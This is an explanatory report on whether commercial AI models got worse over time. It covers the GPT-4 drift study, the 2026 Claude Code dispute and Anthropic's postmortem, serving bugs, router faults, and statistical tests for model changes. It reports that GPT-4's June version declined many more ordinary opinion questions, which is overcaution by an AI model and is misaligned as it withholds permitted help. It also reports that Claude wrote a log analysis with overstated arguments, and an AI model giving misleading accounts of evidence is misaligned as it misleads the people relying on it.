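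The study also can't show how much of the change was specific to sensitive topics, because it had no matched control questions, such as one about legal ways to make money. The closest were the opinion-poll questions that the researchers added in the revised paper. One was whether the United States will be more or less important in the world in 30 years. The March version's answer was "less important", while the June version's response was that the question was subjective and that it had no personal opinions. GPT-4's answer rate on the poll questions fell from 97.6 percent in March to about 22 percent in June.

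The June version answered about a quarter as many questions as the March version on each of the two sets, one covering ordinary matters of opinion and the other dangerous subjects. The small changes on the medical exam and the visual puzzles suggest that the drop in answers did not extend to every kind of question, but those tasks are too different from the two sets to serve as matched controls.

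### From "changed" to "worse"

The first version appeared when many users already believed GPT-4 had declined. Digital Trends quoted a widely shared post that began "GPT-4 is getting worse over time, not better." The poster described the earlier evidence as anecdotal and added, "But now we know." Popular Science's headline was *ChatGPT’s accuracy has gotten worse, study shows*. The German broadcaster DW quoted a user who thought OpenAI was making the answers worse to sell subscriptions, then reported that a new study "backs up such claims".

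Some reports also misdescribed the experiment. In Fortune's *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem…*, Confino (2023) wrote that GPT-4 had correctly identified 17077 as prime 97.6 percent of the times it was asked. In fact, the researchers had asked about each of 500 different numbers and given 17077 as an example. The mistake hid the flaw in the test, because readers who think the study used only one number have no reason to ask whether all the numbers were prime.

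*ChatGPT Ain’t What It Used to Be* misstates part of the critique. It says that Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on non-primes and "obtained far better performance". That was true of the June GPT-4, which called nearly every number composite, but the March version did far worse on composites than on primes.

The researchers had been more careful, writing that both models had become substantially worse on some tasks and better on others. Zou told Confino that the main message was that such changes happen, and he told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general. But the first version's abstract gave the two prime-number scores and omitted that the test set contained no composite numbers. The October revision replaced those scores with 84 and 51 percent, and a later workshop paper, *Analyzing ChatGPT’s Behavior Shifts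 Over Time*, kept the corrected figures.

### Which questions the snapshots could answer

The study showed that two versions of GPT-4, released three months apart, responded very differently to the same prompts. On 20 July, two days after the paper appeared, OpenAI added a note to its June announcement, saying that most of its measures had improved but acknowledging that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse". It also extended developers' access to the March version until at least June 2024.

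The study did not show that GPT-4 was worse overall. Some evidence for that came in December, from a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) rated the March version 1201 and the June version 1152, which means voters would be expected to prefer the March version about 57 percent of the time in a direct comparison. Because visitors asked their own questions, the ratings are better evidence that the update disappointed users than the study's test on prime numbers. But they don't distinguish mistakes from refusals or from a style that people liked less, and LMSYS wrote that it was still unclear what was going on.

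The comparison also could not show why the model changed. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Zaharia confirmed the researchers were not suggesting that OpenAI had deliberately degraded GPT-4 to save money. The June version's much shorter answers to the mathematics questions would fit that motive, but its answers to the coding problems were longer than before. OpenAI's July note lists refusals among the things the company was trying to improve, so OpenAI probably intended at least some of the change in how GPT-4 handled sensitive questions. The note also lists following instructions, so the loss of step-by-step reasoning was probably an accident. Zou's explanation was that tuning a model to do better at one task can make it worse at others, though he could not see what OpenAI had done.

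The researchers tested the API, not ChatGPT, despite the study's title. Many of the complaints were about the app, and the first of these came before the June version was released. Checking them in the same way would have required dated copies of the whole app, which OpenAI did not offer.

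## Session logs: the Claude Code dispute of spring 2026

Claude Code keeps a log of every session on the user's computer. The log records each prompt and each file the model reads or edits. Until March 2026, it also included a text version of the model's reasoning. When users began to complain that spring that Claude Code had got worse, one of them could go back through two months of logs and count these records.

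On 2 April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chip maker AMD, filed issue 42796 on Claude Code's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, she wrote that Claude had regressed so far that it "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". She attached an analysis of 6,852 session files, which contained 17,871 blocks of reasoning, which Anthropic calls "thinking", and 234,760 tool calls, or single actions such as reading a file, editing it or running a command.

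Press reports attributed the logs to AMD or to Laurenzo's team, but the logs seem to come from a single engineer. The same text appears in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, under the account name benvanik (2026), with a note that Claude produced it from "my extensive data". TechRadar quotes Laurenzo as writing that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences, but this evidence is anecdotal.

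### What the engineer counted

The logs run from 30 January to 1 April and cover four programming projects. The engineer remembered January as the best month, but most logs from that month had been lost, so the analysis uses the two weeks from 30 January as its "good" period.

| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file that Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
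| Self-corrections such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

A model that edits a file without reading it can easily break the surrounding code, and the engineer complained about this. In the last nine days of the logs, he interrupted Claude 11.4 times per 1,000 tool calls.

The engineer also estimated how much Claude had been thinking. Claude Code started to hide the text of the thinking on 5 March and hid all of it from 12 March, but each thinking block in the logs still had a "signature", a separate string of characters. In the 7,146 blocks that had both, the lengths of the signature and the text were closely correlated (0.971), so the engineer could estimate the length of the text from that of the signature. By this estimate, the median block was about 2,200 characters long until 8 February, 720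 in late February, 560 in the first days of March and 600 from 12 March.

The fall from 2,200 to 720 is 67 percent. VentureBeat reports that on 7 April a developer posted on X that someone had "actually measured" how much dumber Claude had become, and gave the same figure. If he took the figure from this analysis, he was presenting an estimated drop in the length of Claude's reasoning as a drop in its intelligence.

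### How good the baseline was

The good period contains only about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 between 8 and 23 March. The smaller figure is inferred from the 72 edits Claude made without reading the file first, which were 6.2 percent of the total. The engineer also changed how he worked, from one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project in February to between five and ten or more across ten projects in early March. A sceptic on Hacker News wondered whether dozens of agents adding 100,000 lines of code in a weekend had left an unmaintainable codebase.

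The ratio of reads to edits can also change sharply for no known reason. Its largest drop, from 21.8 in the last days of January to 6.3 the following week, came before the first change that Anthropic later named. The analysis does not separate its figures by model, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, so an older model may have done some of the work in the good period.

Opus 4.6 itself wrote the analysis, and some of the arguments are poor. The engineer had written a script that stopped Claude from ending its turn with phrases like "should I continue?", and the script did this 173 times between 8 and 25 March. The analysis emphasizes that this had never happened before, but the script probably didn't exist earlier, because the engineer wrote it after Claude had begun to use such phrases. According to the analysis, Claude Code's requests to Anthropic's servers also rose 80-fold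 from February to March, from 1,498 to 119,341, while the number of prompts hardly changed. But the engineer typed 5,608 prompts in February, and a prompt normally needs at least one request, so the February count must be missing most of the requests.

Another weak argument in the analysis is that Anthropic was rationing thinking when its servers were busy. Before 8 March, the longest median signature for any hour of the day was 2.6 times as long as the shortest. Afterwards it was 8.8 times as long, which was presented as a sign of rationing. But the top hour, 1 a.m., had only 13 blocks, and the next, 6 a.m., had 50. Without those two hours, the ratio is 2.6 again.

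Even so, Claude did start to work differently for this engineer, and he had to correct it far more often. But the logs can't separate a change in Claude from a change in the work. To do that, he would have needed to give Claude some of his early tasks again, starting from the same code.

### Cherny's reply

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, answered on GitHub on 6 April and copied his answer to Hacker News, in the thread *Issue*. He wrote that hiding the thinking changed only the display, not the thinking itself. Claude Code had been showing summaries, and leaving them out made it faster. He suspected that when Claude analysed the logs, it mistakenly took the missing text to mean that the thinking had not happened.

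The engineer's own figures support Cherny on the first point, since the estimated length of the thinking was about the same just before Claude Code hid it (560 characters) as afterwards (600). Cherny's suspicion about the analysis is mostly wrong, because it used the signatures to get around the missing text and dated most of the fall to February, when the text was still there. However, McCanna also points out that the thinking text in the local logs is a summary of the model's reasoning. So the 2,200 characters were the length of a summary, and a change in how Anthropic wrote summaries could have looked like a change in how long Claude thought.

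Cherny accepted that two changes would have affected how much Claude thought. On 9 February, when it launched Opus 4.6, Anthropic made "adaptive thinking" the default, meaning that the model sets how long it thinks instead of working to a fixed budget. On 3 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to medium. Users could reverse both changes.

Shortly before Cherny's answer appeared on Hacker News, the analyst wrote in the same thread that he already had effort at its maximum and adaptive thinking off, and that Claude still did badly. He did not say when he had chosen those settings. If he had used them since early February, neither change could explain his logs, but if he chose them only after the work got worse, the changes could explain much of the decline.

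Some hours later Cherny, writing as bcherny, reported on five session transcripts that another user had sent him. He confirmed that every request had gone out at high effort, so the lower default was not to blame. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it made things up, including a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny thought adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning. He said his team was investigating, and he suggested turning adaptive thinking off. Two people in the discussion said this helped a lot, but the user who had sent the transcripts tried it and soon posted more failures.

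That is a small sample, and Cherny only pointed to a likely cause. Still, it is the best evidence that something was wrong beyond a changed setting and users' expectations, and it came from someone who could see what Claude had done on each turn.

### The BridgeBench retest

On 12 April BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models make things up, posted that Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3 percent to 68.3 percent, moving it from second place to tenth. BridgeMind called this proof that the model had been "nerfed". VentureBeat reports that the post spread widely.

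Paul Calcraft, a software and AI researcher outside Anthropic, objected that the first run had used six tasks and the second had used 30. On the six tasks that both runs shared, the score had gone from 87.6 to 85.4 percent. Most of that small drop came from one made-up answer, and BridgeMind had not repeated the task to see whether it would happen again. (Calcraft's 87.6 does not match BridgeMind's 83.3 for what should be the same six tasks, so the two probably scored them differently.)

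Opus 4.6 averaged 68.3 over all 30 tasks and 85.4 on the shared six, so if each task counted equally, it averaged about 64 on the 24 new ones. BridgeMind had mainly added harder questions. This is a simpler version of the mistake with GPT-4 and the prime numbers, where changing the mix of questions could also reverse the result. It neither supports nor refutes the complaints about Claude Code, because a good score on six short tasks is weak evidence of how well the model works in long programming sessions.

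Reassuring results have the same limitation. One commenter on Hacker News pointed to a public tracker of Claude Code's performance that showed no problem. But a tracker that starts a new session for each task would have missed one of the faults Anthropic later found, which began only after a session had been idle for an hour.

### What Anthropic found

On 23 April Anthropic published an account of three changes that had made Claude Code worse. The changes had also affected Cowork, its assistant for office work, and the toolkit developers use to build their own agents. Anthropic said the API was not affected. The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a general but uneven decline.

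The first was a cut in the default effort, which Anthropic dated to 4 March, a day later than Cherny had. Anthropic said that it had restored the old default on 7 April, but its *Changelog* (2026) shows that the default went back to high that day only for Team and Enterprise customers and for those who use Claude Code with an API key or through a cloud platform. Individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans got the higher default about two weeks later, as Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* confirms. It came in version 2.1.117, one release after the version that Anthropic said had resolved everything.

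The second was a fault in how Claude Code handled earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally sends the model the whole conversation at every turn, including the model's own reasoning, so that the reasons for earlier edits stay available. Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of that text, called a cache, to avoid processing it again, but the copy expires after an hour without activity. On 26 March Anthropic released a change that was supposed to drop the old reasoning once, when a user came back after such a break, because the server then had to process everything again anyway.

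Because of a fault, Claude Code dropped Claude's earlier thinking at every turn for the rest of a session and kept only the latest block. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, so it forgot things and repeated itself. If the user wrote something while Claude was in the middle of a task, even the thinking behind that task disappeared. The servers could also no longer reuse their stored copies of the session, and Anthropic believes this is why some subscribers used up their allowance unusually fast. Its engineers needed more than a week to find the cause, partly because an unrelated change to how thinking was displayed suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions. They fixed it on 10 April.

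The third was the system prompt's request for shorter answers, in place from 16 to 20 April. It limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic later measured a 3 percent drop with both Opus 4.6 and its successor, Opus 4.7, on one evaluation out of a broader set. Detecting a drop that small would take many repeated runs.

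Willison, who had doubted the complaints about GPT-4 in 2023, wrote that this time the complaints were "grounded in real problems", but that the problems were in the harness and not in the models.

### The dates don't match

It would be natural to read Anthropic's account as confirmation of the analysis that Laurenzo had filed three weeks earlier. The dates say otherwise.

| Change | When it applied | What it could explain in the logs |
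|---|---|---|
| Adaptive thinking as the default | From 9 February | Shorter thinking and fewer reads from mid-February |
| Medium effort as the default | From 3 or 4 March | Some of the further decline in March |
| Hidden thinking | From 5 March, complete by 12 March | The missing text, but not worse work |
| Fault that erased earlier thinking | 26 March to 10 April | Some of the trouble in the last week |
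| Length limit | 16 to 20 April | Nothing, since the logs end on 1 April |

About three-quarters of the drop in files read per edit, from 6.6 to 2.0, happened before Anthropic changed the default effort. Claude was already reading only 3.2 files per edit in the week of 23 February. More than nine-tenths of the drop in the estimated length of its thinking also came before that change. None of the three changes in Anthropic's account could have caused these earlier declines.

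The new default of medium effort is a reasonable explanation for some of what followed. It applied to the engineer's Max plan, and in March the ratio of reads to edits fell further while the interruptions tripled. But the estimated length of thinking hardly fell after the change, and if he really had effort set to maximum throughout, the default never affected him.

The fault of 26 March seems to fit the end of the logs better, since interruptions nearly doubled again after 23 March and users would have to correct a model that kept losing its earlier reasoning. But the rise started before the fault did, and the fault affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour. It may not have affected the engineer's sessions at all if the display change that suppressed it was the one that had hidden his thinking text. He could check by comparing the sessions that had a long break with those that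 did not.

Adaptive thinking is one possible explanation for the February decline. It started at the right time and would have had the right effect, and Cherny had seen it fail in another user's sessions. Yet Anthropic did not list it among the causes in its account, or report having investigated it and ruled it out. The arrival of a new model fits the dates just as well, and the engineer's growing number of sessions may have added to the decline. It is quite possible that all three contributed, but the published figures are not enough to determine how much each did.

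### Was it deliberate?

The fault that erased earlier thinking is the easiest to judge, because Anthropic meant to clear old thinking only once after a long break, not at every turn. The harm from both this fault and the length limit was incidental, but the company was not open about either at the time. The release notes for 16 April do not mention a length limit. Those for 10 April list dozens of repairs but omit the fix for the erased thinking, which mattered most to people whose sessions had been going wrong. Nothing suggests that Anthropic hid either problem on purpose, but a subscriber who read every release note would have learned of both only on 23 April.

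The main dispute is about the effort setting. Throughout April, Cherny and a colleague, Thariq Shihipar, repeated Anthropic's position that it had changed a setting, told users about it and let them change it back. Cherny answered the claim that the company had secretly nerfed Claude Code with "This is false." He was largely right about the secrecy, because Anthropic's March release notes announced the new default for Max and Team subscribers and called medium effort "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness".

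Some users had not seen the notice, and others could not act on it. One user who replied to bcherny had learned of the change only after the quality of Claude's output "nosedived", and had lost about a day's work. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Pro subscribers who used Cowork or Claude's desktop app could not change the effort. These subscribers were paying the same price for a weaker product.

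Many users also blamed a shortage of computing capacity, and Gergely asked in *The Pulse* whether one had turned Anthropic against developers. The company did face some kind of shortage, because on 26 March it announced that subscribers would reach their limits sooner at busy hours, to "manage growing demand". A model that thinks less also costs less to run, and because subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, Anthropic keeps the savings. In *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (Axios, 2026), Anthropic said that the change in effort had nothing to do with computing constraints or with Mythos, the larger model it was then testing.

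The evidence that Anthropic lowered the effort to free up capacity is circumstantial, and nobody has produced a document or a witness to confirm it. Cherny described medium effort as a good point on a curve of intelligence against "latency/cost", so cost was a factor, but he may have meant the cost to users, whose allowances lasted longer when Claude thought less. Anthropic also restored high effort first to customers who pay by the token and last to individuals on a flat fee, which suggests that capacity mattered. But the first group included Team customers, who are subscribers too, and individuals have smaller allowances that high effort would exhaust sooner.

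Anthropic said, "We never intentionally degrade our models". Whether that is true depends less on the company's motive than it seems to. If "our models" means the weights, nothing in this dispute contradicts the statement. But subscribers pay for Claude Code, and Anthropic chose to lower its default effort, as users said. It misjudged how much they would mind and later called the decision "the wrong tradeoff". On the evidence so far, Anthropic reduced quality deliberately and mostly openly, and a desire for speed is enough to explain why.

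Cherny also said that Anthropic would ideally have set medium effort from the start. Subscribers would then have had the same answers in March, but no better answers from February to compare them with. Anthropic has since taken roughly that approach with Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. According to its *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the model defaults to medium effort, and adaptive thinking is always on.

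## Companies' own incident reports: serving faults and changed settings

Anthropic had faced a similar dispute in the summer of 2025. Users complained for weeks about Claude's answers, and the company eventually traced the problem to faults in the systems that run its models. It explained the faults in stages, and its early notices were incomplete.

On 29 August Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.1 had given worse answers to some requests between 25 and 28 August. Willison put the duration at 56.5 hours and found the case notable because complaints of this kind often turn out to be unfounded. He recalled Anthropic's assurance that it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number. That practice didn't prevent this problem, because the company had changed its inference stack, the software that runs the weights. In the notice, preserved in IsDown's *Outage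 in Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic said that it often changes this software for efficiency but always intends to keep the quality the same.

Anthropic's status page *Model output quality* (2025) shows that the company expanded its account of the problems in stages. On 9 September it reported two more bugs, one of which had affected Claude Sonnet 4 for almost a month. Three days later it added an older model, Opus 3, to the list of affected models. It published a full engineering report on 17 September.

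### Three faults in serving Claude

In that report Anthropic described three faults that overlapped in time.

| Fault | Models and dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August, with repairs complete in mid-September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September | Not published |
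| Error in choosing the next token | Haiku 3.5, 26 August–4 September; possibly Opus 3 until 12 September, and some Sonnet 4 | Not published |

The misrouted requests went to servers that Anthropic was preparing for texts of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more short requests to the million-token servers. The worst hour was on 31 August. About 30 percent of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic didn't explain why these servers gave worse answers to short requests, or how much worse the answers were.

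The fault also affected users unevenly, which the overall share of 0.8 percent doesn't show. The routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up requests usually went there too. One programmer could therefore get repeated bad responses while a colleague noticed nothing, and both could report their experience accurately. Sonnet 4 customers on Amazon's cloud service were affected far less, with a peak of 0.18 percent of requests.

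The corrupted output came from a configuration error on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A speed optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The dates and models match those of the 56.5-hour fault, so the two were almost certainly the same. In that case the notice of 29 August was incomplete, since Sonnet 4 also had the fault and kept it for another four days.

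Another error affected how the server chose tokens. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The server keeps the most likely ones, typically enough to cover 99 or 99.9 percent of the total probability, and picks one of them at random. Claude is too large for a single chip, so the server has to compare probabilities across many chips, which takes time. Anthropic used a faster method called approximate top-k to find the most likely tokens, which should make mistakes only among the unlikely ones.

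In December 2024 the company's engineers had noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared when the temperature was zero. Some steps of the calculation used a 16-bit number format and others a 32-bit one, so they could rank different tokens as most likely. The engineers added a workaround. On 26 August 2025 they released what they believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, which sometimes made the shortcut return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

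Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 97 percent after the words "The capital of France is". If the server loses that token, it has to choose among the tokens that share the other 3 percent, and the model continues from that choice. This damages the output far more than ordinary rounding differences do.

The bug appeared or disappeared depending on what the chips had calculated just before and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it only for Haiku 3.5. On 9 September the company said the bug had affected some Sonnet 4 requests, but by 17 September it had failed to reproduce the bug on that model and said only that those requests could have been affected. The notices therefore erred in both directions, which looks more like engineers still working out what had happened than a prepared story.

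### Why Anthropic's tests missed them

Before releasing a change, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try the model, and gave the change to a small group of users. These checks didn't catch the problems users were reporting. One reason the company gave is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A stray token in the middle of an answer may annoy the reader but leave the final result correct, in which case a benchmark that grades only the result won't detect it.

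The company also admitted that it had relied on noisy evaluations. As a hypothetical example, suppose misrouting lowered accuracy on the affected requests by 10 points. Average accuracy would fall by only 1.6 points in the worst hour, when 16 percent of requests were misrouted, and by less than a tenth of a point at the original rate of 0.8 percent. A 500-question test of a model that gets 80 percent right has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so it would miss the fault nearly every time, though some users would be getting bad answers all day.

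Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the live systems, which suggests that it hadn't been doing so. A test that ran on correctly configured servers could not have detected misrouting. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited when engineers could read users' conversations, especially those not sent in as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't see the failures users described. The reports they did have were confusing because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that developers commenting on the report cited the difficulty of running one service on three kinds of hardware.

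### Was Anthropic saving money?

Anthropic wrote in its September report, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load," and blamed the bugs alone.

One customer had doubted Anthropic's earlier notices. In I Like Kill Nerds' *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), he pointed out that the quality problems overlapped with new usage limits on 28 August. He thought Anthropic might have lowered quality on purpose to manage the load, and challenged it to publish its change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times. Eight days later, Anthropic published some of the percentages and many of the dates, but no change logs.

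The symptoms are evidence against his suspicion, since putting Thai words into English answers saves no money, and sending short requests to servers built for very long ones doesn't obviously save any either. But he was close to the truth about where the faults came from. The corrupted output resulted from an attempt to make the chips faster, and approximate top-k was a shortcut that Anthropic used for speed. A company that serves millions of people is always looking for such savings, and each one could accidentally make the answers worse. This evidence suggests that the decline was unintended, though efficiency work played a large part in it.

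He also complained that Opus 4.1 had been "awful", losing track of a 7,000-word document after 2,000 words. Anthropic was still investigating reports about that model on 9 September, but its final report lists only four days in August when Opus 4.1 was faulty. If his bad session fell outside those days, the report doesn't explain it, and the cause may have been an ordinary failure or a fault that Anthropic never found.

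### GPT-5's broken switch

OpenAI gave a much shorter explanation for the disappointing launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was a group of models with an automatic switch between them. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*, the switch sent each prompt to one of four variants (regular, mini, nano and pro), with an optional "thinking" mode for harder problems. A subscriber who asked GPT-5 a question could therefore get an answer from a small model.

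The next day Sam Altman posted that the switch had broken and been "out of commission for a chunk of the day", so that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". He promised to change the "decision boundary", the point at which the switch prefers one model to another, so that people would get the right model more often. He also promised to make it clearer which model was answering and to let paying subscribers go back to GPT-4o (post reproduced in Willison, 2025).

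An outage is an accident that ends when someone repairs it, while a badly placed decision boundary is a design choice that sends people to the wrong model even when everything works. aggregoctt's *The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess*, a reposted news article, reports that the switch chose weaker variants unless users added words like "think harder". If so, the boundary probably mattered a good deal, because a completely broken switch would not have responded to those words.

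Some of the disappointment was unrelated to the switch. Information Age's *OpenAI changing ChatGPT-5 after user backlash* reports that GPT-5 still appeared to make the same kinds of mathematics and spelling mistakes as earlier models. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) suggests that expectations were also too high after years of promises. Altman did not say what share of prompts was affected or how many hours "a chunk of the day" meant. There was also no earlier version of GPT-5 to compare with, so "dumber" could only mean worse than the models it replaced or than what OpenAI had advertised.

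The admission is believable, though limited, and it means that at least part of the decline came from a fault rather than from the model itself. It was also the most convenient explanation available to OpenAI, because a repaired fault is less damaging than a new flagship model that people don't like.

Users continued to suspect the switch with the later GPT-5.2. In *Model selection not being honored*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, people who had chosen the "Thinking" version complained that the faster "Instant" model seemed to be answering instead, mostly when they asked for translations or grammar fixes. They inferred this from how the answers looked, but a reasoning model's answers could look the same if it did little reasoning on easy requests. The thread doesn't contain enough evidence to tell which happened.

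### The "juice" number of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its best model. OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-5.6 Sol*, lists six settings for reasoning effort, from "none" to "max". These settings correspond to a number that users call "juice" and take as a measure of how much the model may think. In June, Digital Today had reported an unconfirmed leak that the number would rise from 768 to 960.

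So many people used Sol in its first two days that OpenAI changed its usage rules. On 12 July Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI wrote that the company was temporarily removing a five-hour usage limit for paying customers and making Sol more efficient "across the board" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He didn't mention reasoning effort. OpenAI said the improved efficiency made the extra access possible, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Temporarily Expands GPT-5.6 Sol Access for Paid Users* (2026).

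A user called Lentils wrote that Sol's "juice values", OpenAI's internal term for reasoning effort, had been "severely degraded" since release day, and that this was probably why it now felt faster and more efficient. The blogger thezvi printed the complaint in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, along with a reply from Sottiaux, who posts as Tibo. The reply began "No nerfing, only good stuff!" Sottiaux said OpenAI had been investigating why Sol was using up subscribers' allowances faster than intended. As part of that work, it had run experiments that changed the reasoning effort, and had since reversed them.

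### What a number from the model is worth

Lentils didn't explain how he got his figures. People usually get a juice value by asking the model to repeat it from its hidden instructions, which is a weak method because the model can make up a plausible number or repeat one from its training data or the user's question. A tester would have to ask in many new sessions, without suggesting an answer, and check that the number stays the same at one setting and rises at the next. Even if the number is correct, the setting has no published unit. Halving it may not halve the amount of thinking, and is even less likely to make the answers half as good.

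In this case the number seems to have been correct on the main point. Lentils noted that the values for Terra and Luna, the two cheaper models in the family, had not changed. That works as a rough control, because a general change in how OpenAI's models answer questions about themselves should have affected all three. The figures alone would have been only a lead, but Sottiaux then confirmed that juice values exist and that OpenAI had changed them.

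But he didn't say how far the values had moved, for how long, or for how many customers. He also didn't say that they had gone down, though that is the natural reading if the aim was to trace excess usage. According to thezvi, who gives no source, Sol spent its first few days thinking one level harder than its setting. If so, part of the fall that Lentils saw may have been a return to what OpenAI had intended.

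Token counts would have been better evidence than juice. Lowering the effort would have reduced the number of reasoning tokens Sol wrote for the same task at the same setting, whereas only making the servers cheaper to run would have left it about the same. Schmalbach logged his use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and reported in *GPT-5.6 Sol Uses Twice the Tokens of GPT-5.5* that Sol used 16.45 million tokens per session, compared with 7.30 million for GPT-5.5, both at the "xhigh" setting. This supports OpenAI's claim that there was extra usage to explain. But he compared the two models on different work, and his totals don't show how much of the increase was reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI staffer maps out which of GPT-5.6 Sol's five reasoning levels fits* also reports that, according to an OpenAI employee, Sol's levels don't correspond to those of GPT-5.5.

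OpenAI deliberately changed Sol's reasoning effort and told customers only after some of them had noticed. Nobody seems to have compared the answers on the same tasks, so it is unknown whether they got worse. Subscribers in the experiment may well have had a weaker product for a few days without being told, even if "no nerfing" fairly describes the purpose.

The same reply mentioned a reduction that outsiders could verify. OpenAI had raised the amount of text that Sol could handle at once in its products to 372,000 tokens, and it now returned the limit to 272,000, the same as for GPT-5.5. Sottiaux said the reason was that people had been charged for more usage than intended under the higher limit, and that OpenAI would work to restore the higher limit within days. On 26 July, Vaughan (2026) found that the list of models that comes with Codex still gave the limit as 272,000, about a quarter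 of what OpenAI advertises for Sol. He noticed that OpenAI's prices rise for prompts above that same length and concluded that the limit was there to control billing, which fits Sottiaux's explanation quite well. The lower limit still makes long sessions worse for programmers, since Codex has to condense the conversation sooner and may drop something important.

### How far to trust the company

Only the company can see the whole system, so no outsider could have worked out that discarding a workaround from December 2024 was damaging answers in August 2025. But the three cases differ a lot in how much outsiders could confirm.

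| Case | What outsiders could check | What rested on the company's word |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Stray characters in saved answers; the same prompts sent through another company's cloud | The share of requests affected; that saving money played no part |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Whether a saved prompt got a better answer the next day | That the switch broke, for how long, and for how many people |
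| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | The limit on text length; tokens used on a repeated task | The size, length and purpose of the experiment on effort |

Corrupted output and the error in choosing tokens affected Anthropic's own service but not the copies of Claude that Amazon and Google sell. Sending the same prompts to both in the last week of August would have been a strong test of whether something was wrong, and anyone could have done it without Anthropic's help. The test was no longer possible once Anthropic had repaired the faults.

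Detail makes a report more credible because it gives critics specific claims to dispute. Anthropic named models, dates and a compiler setting, and thousands of its customers could compare the dates with their own experience. Altman's post contained almost no such detail. But even a detailed report covers only what the company found and decided to publish, so the lack of a report doesn't show that nothing went wrong. Anthropic investigated because complaints kept increasing, and a fault that affected fewer people, or people less likely to complain, might never have led to a report.

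Denials are weaker evidence than admissions because they mostly concern intentions, and their exact wording matters. On 9 September 2025 Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degraded quality "as a result of demand or other factors". By 17 September it had removed "intentionally", which made the promise stronger, and "other factors", which made it narrower. Read literally, the new version was hardly true of the faults in the same report, because a change in how Anthropic balanced the load on its servers had made the misrouting much worse. Anthropic's decision in March 2026 to give up some of Claude Code's quality for speed is compatible with the later promise, provided speed was the real reason, but is harder to reconcile with the earlier one.

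## Statistical tests of whether a served model has changed

Outsiders can test for a change without the company's help. They send the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then check whether the two sets of answers differ more than chance would explain. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing* and tried it on companies that host open models. Open models are the easiest case because the published weights can serve as the reference.

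### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

The main prompts were 25 short extracts from Wikipedia, which the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens. To compare two continuations of the same extract, the test counts the positions at which they have the same token. Let A be the average share of matching positions between two different answers. Then

distance = A(service, service) + A(reference, reference) − 2 × A(service, reference).

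If the service runs the same model in the same way, its answers should match the reference answers as often as the reference answers match each other, and the distance should be close to zero. Suppose two reference answers match at 20 percent of positions on average, two answers from the service match at 24 percent, and a reference answer matches an answer from the service at 19 percent. The distance is then 0.20 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.19 = 0.06. Statisticians call this measure the maximum mean discrepancy.

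Even two sets of answers from the same model will be some distance apart by chance. A tester can estimate this distance by pooling the answers from the service and the reference, repeatedly splitting them at random into two new sets, and calculating the distance each time. If fewer than 5 percent of the random splits produce a distance as large as the original one, the tester concludes that the service and the reference differ.

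The test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent when it used 10 answers per prompt, or 250 from each of the two models being compared. The altered models were either compressed, which means each weight was stored in fewer bits, or watermarked, which means their text carried a hidden pattern that lets a company recognise it as its own. The test detected swaps to a completely different model more easily, but it missed about a quarter of swaps between closely related models, such as the small and large versions of Llama 3.1.

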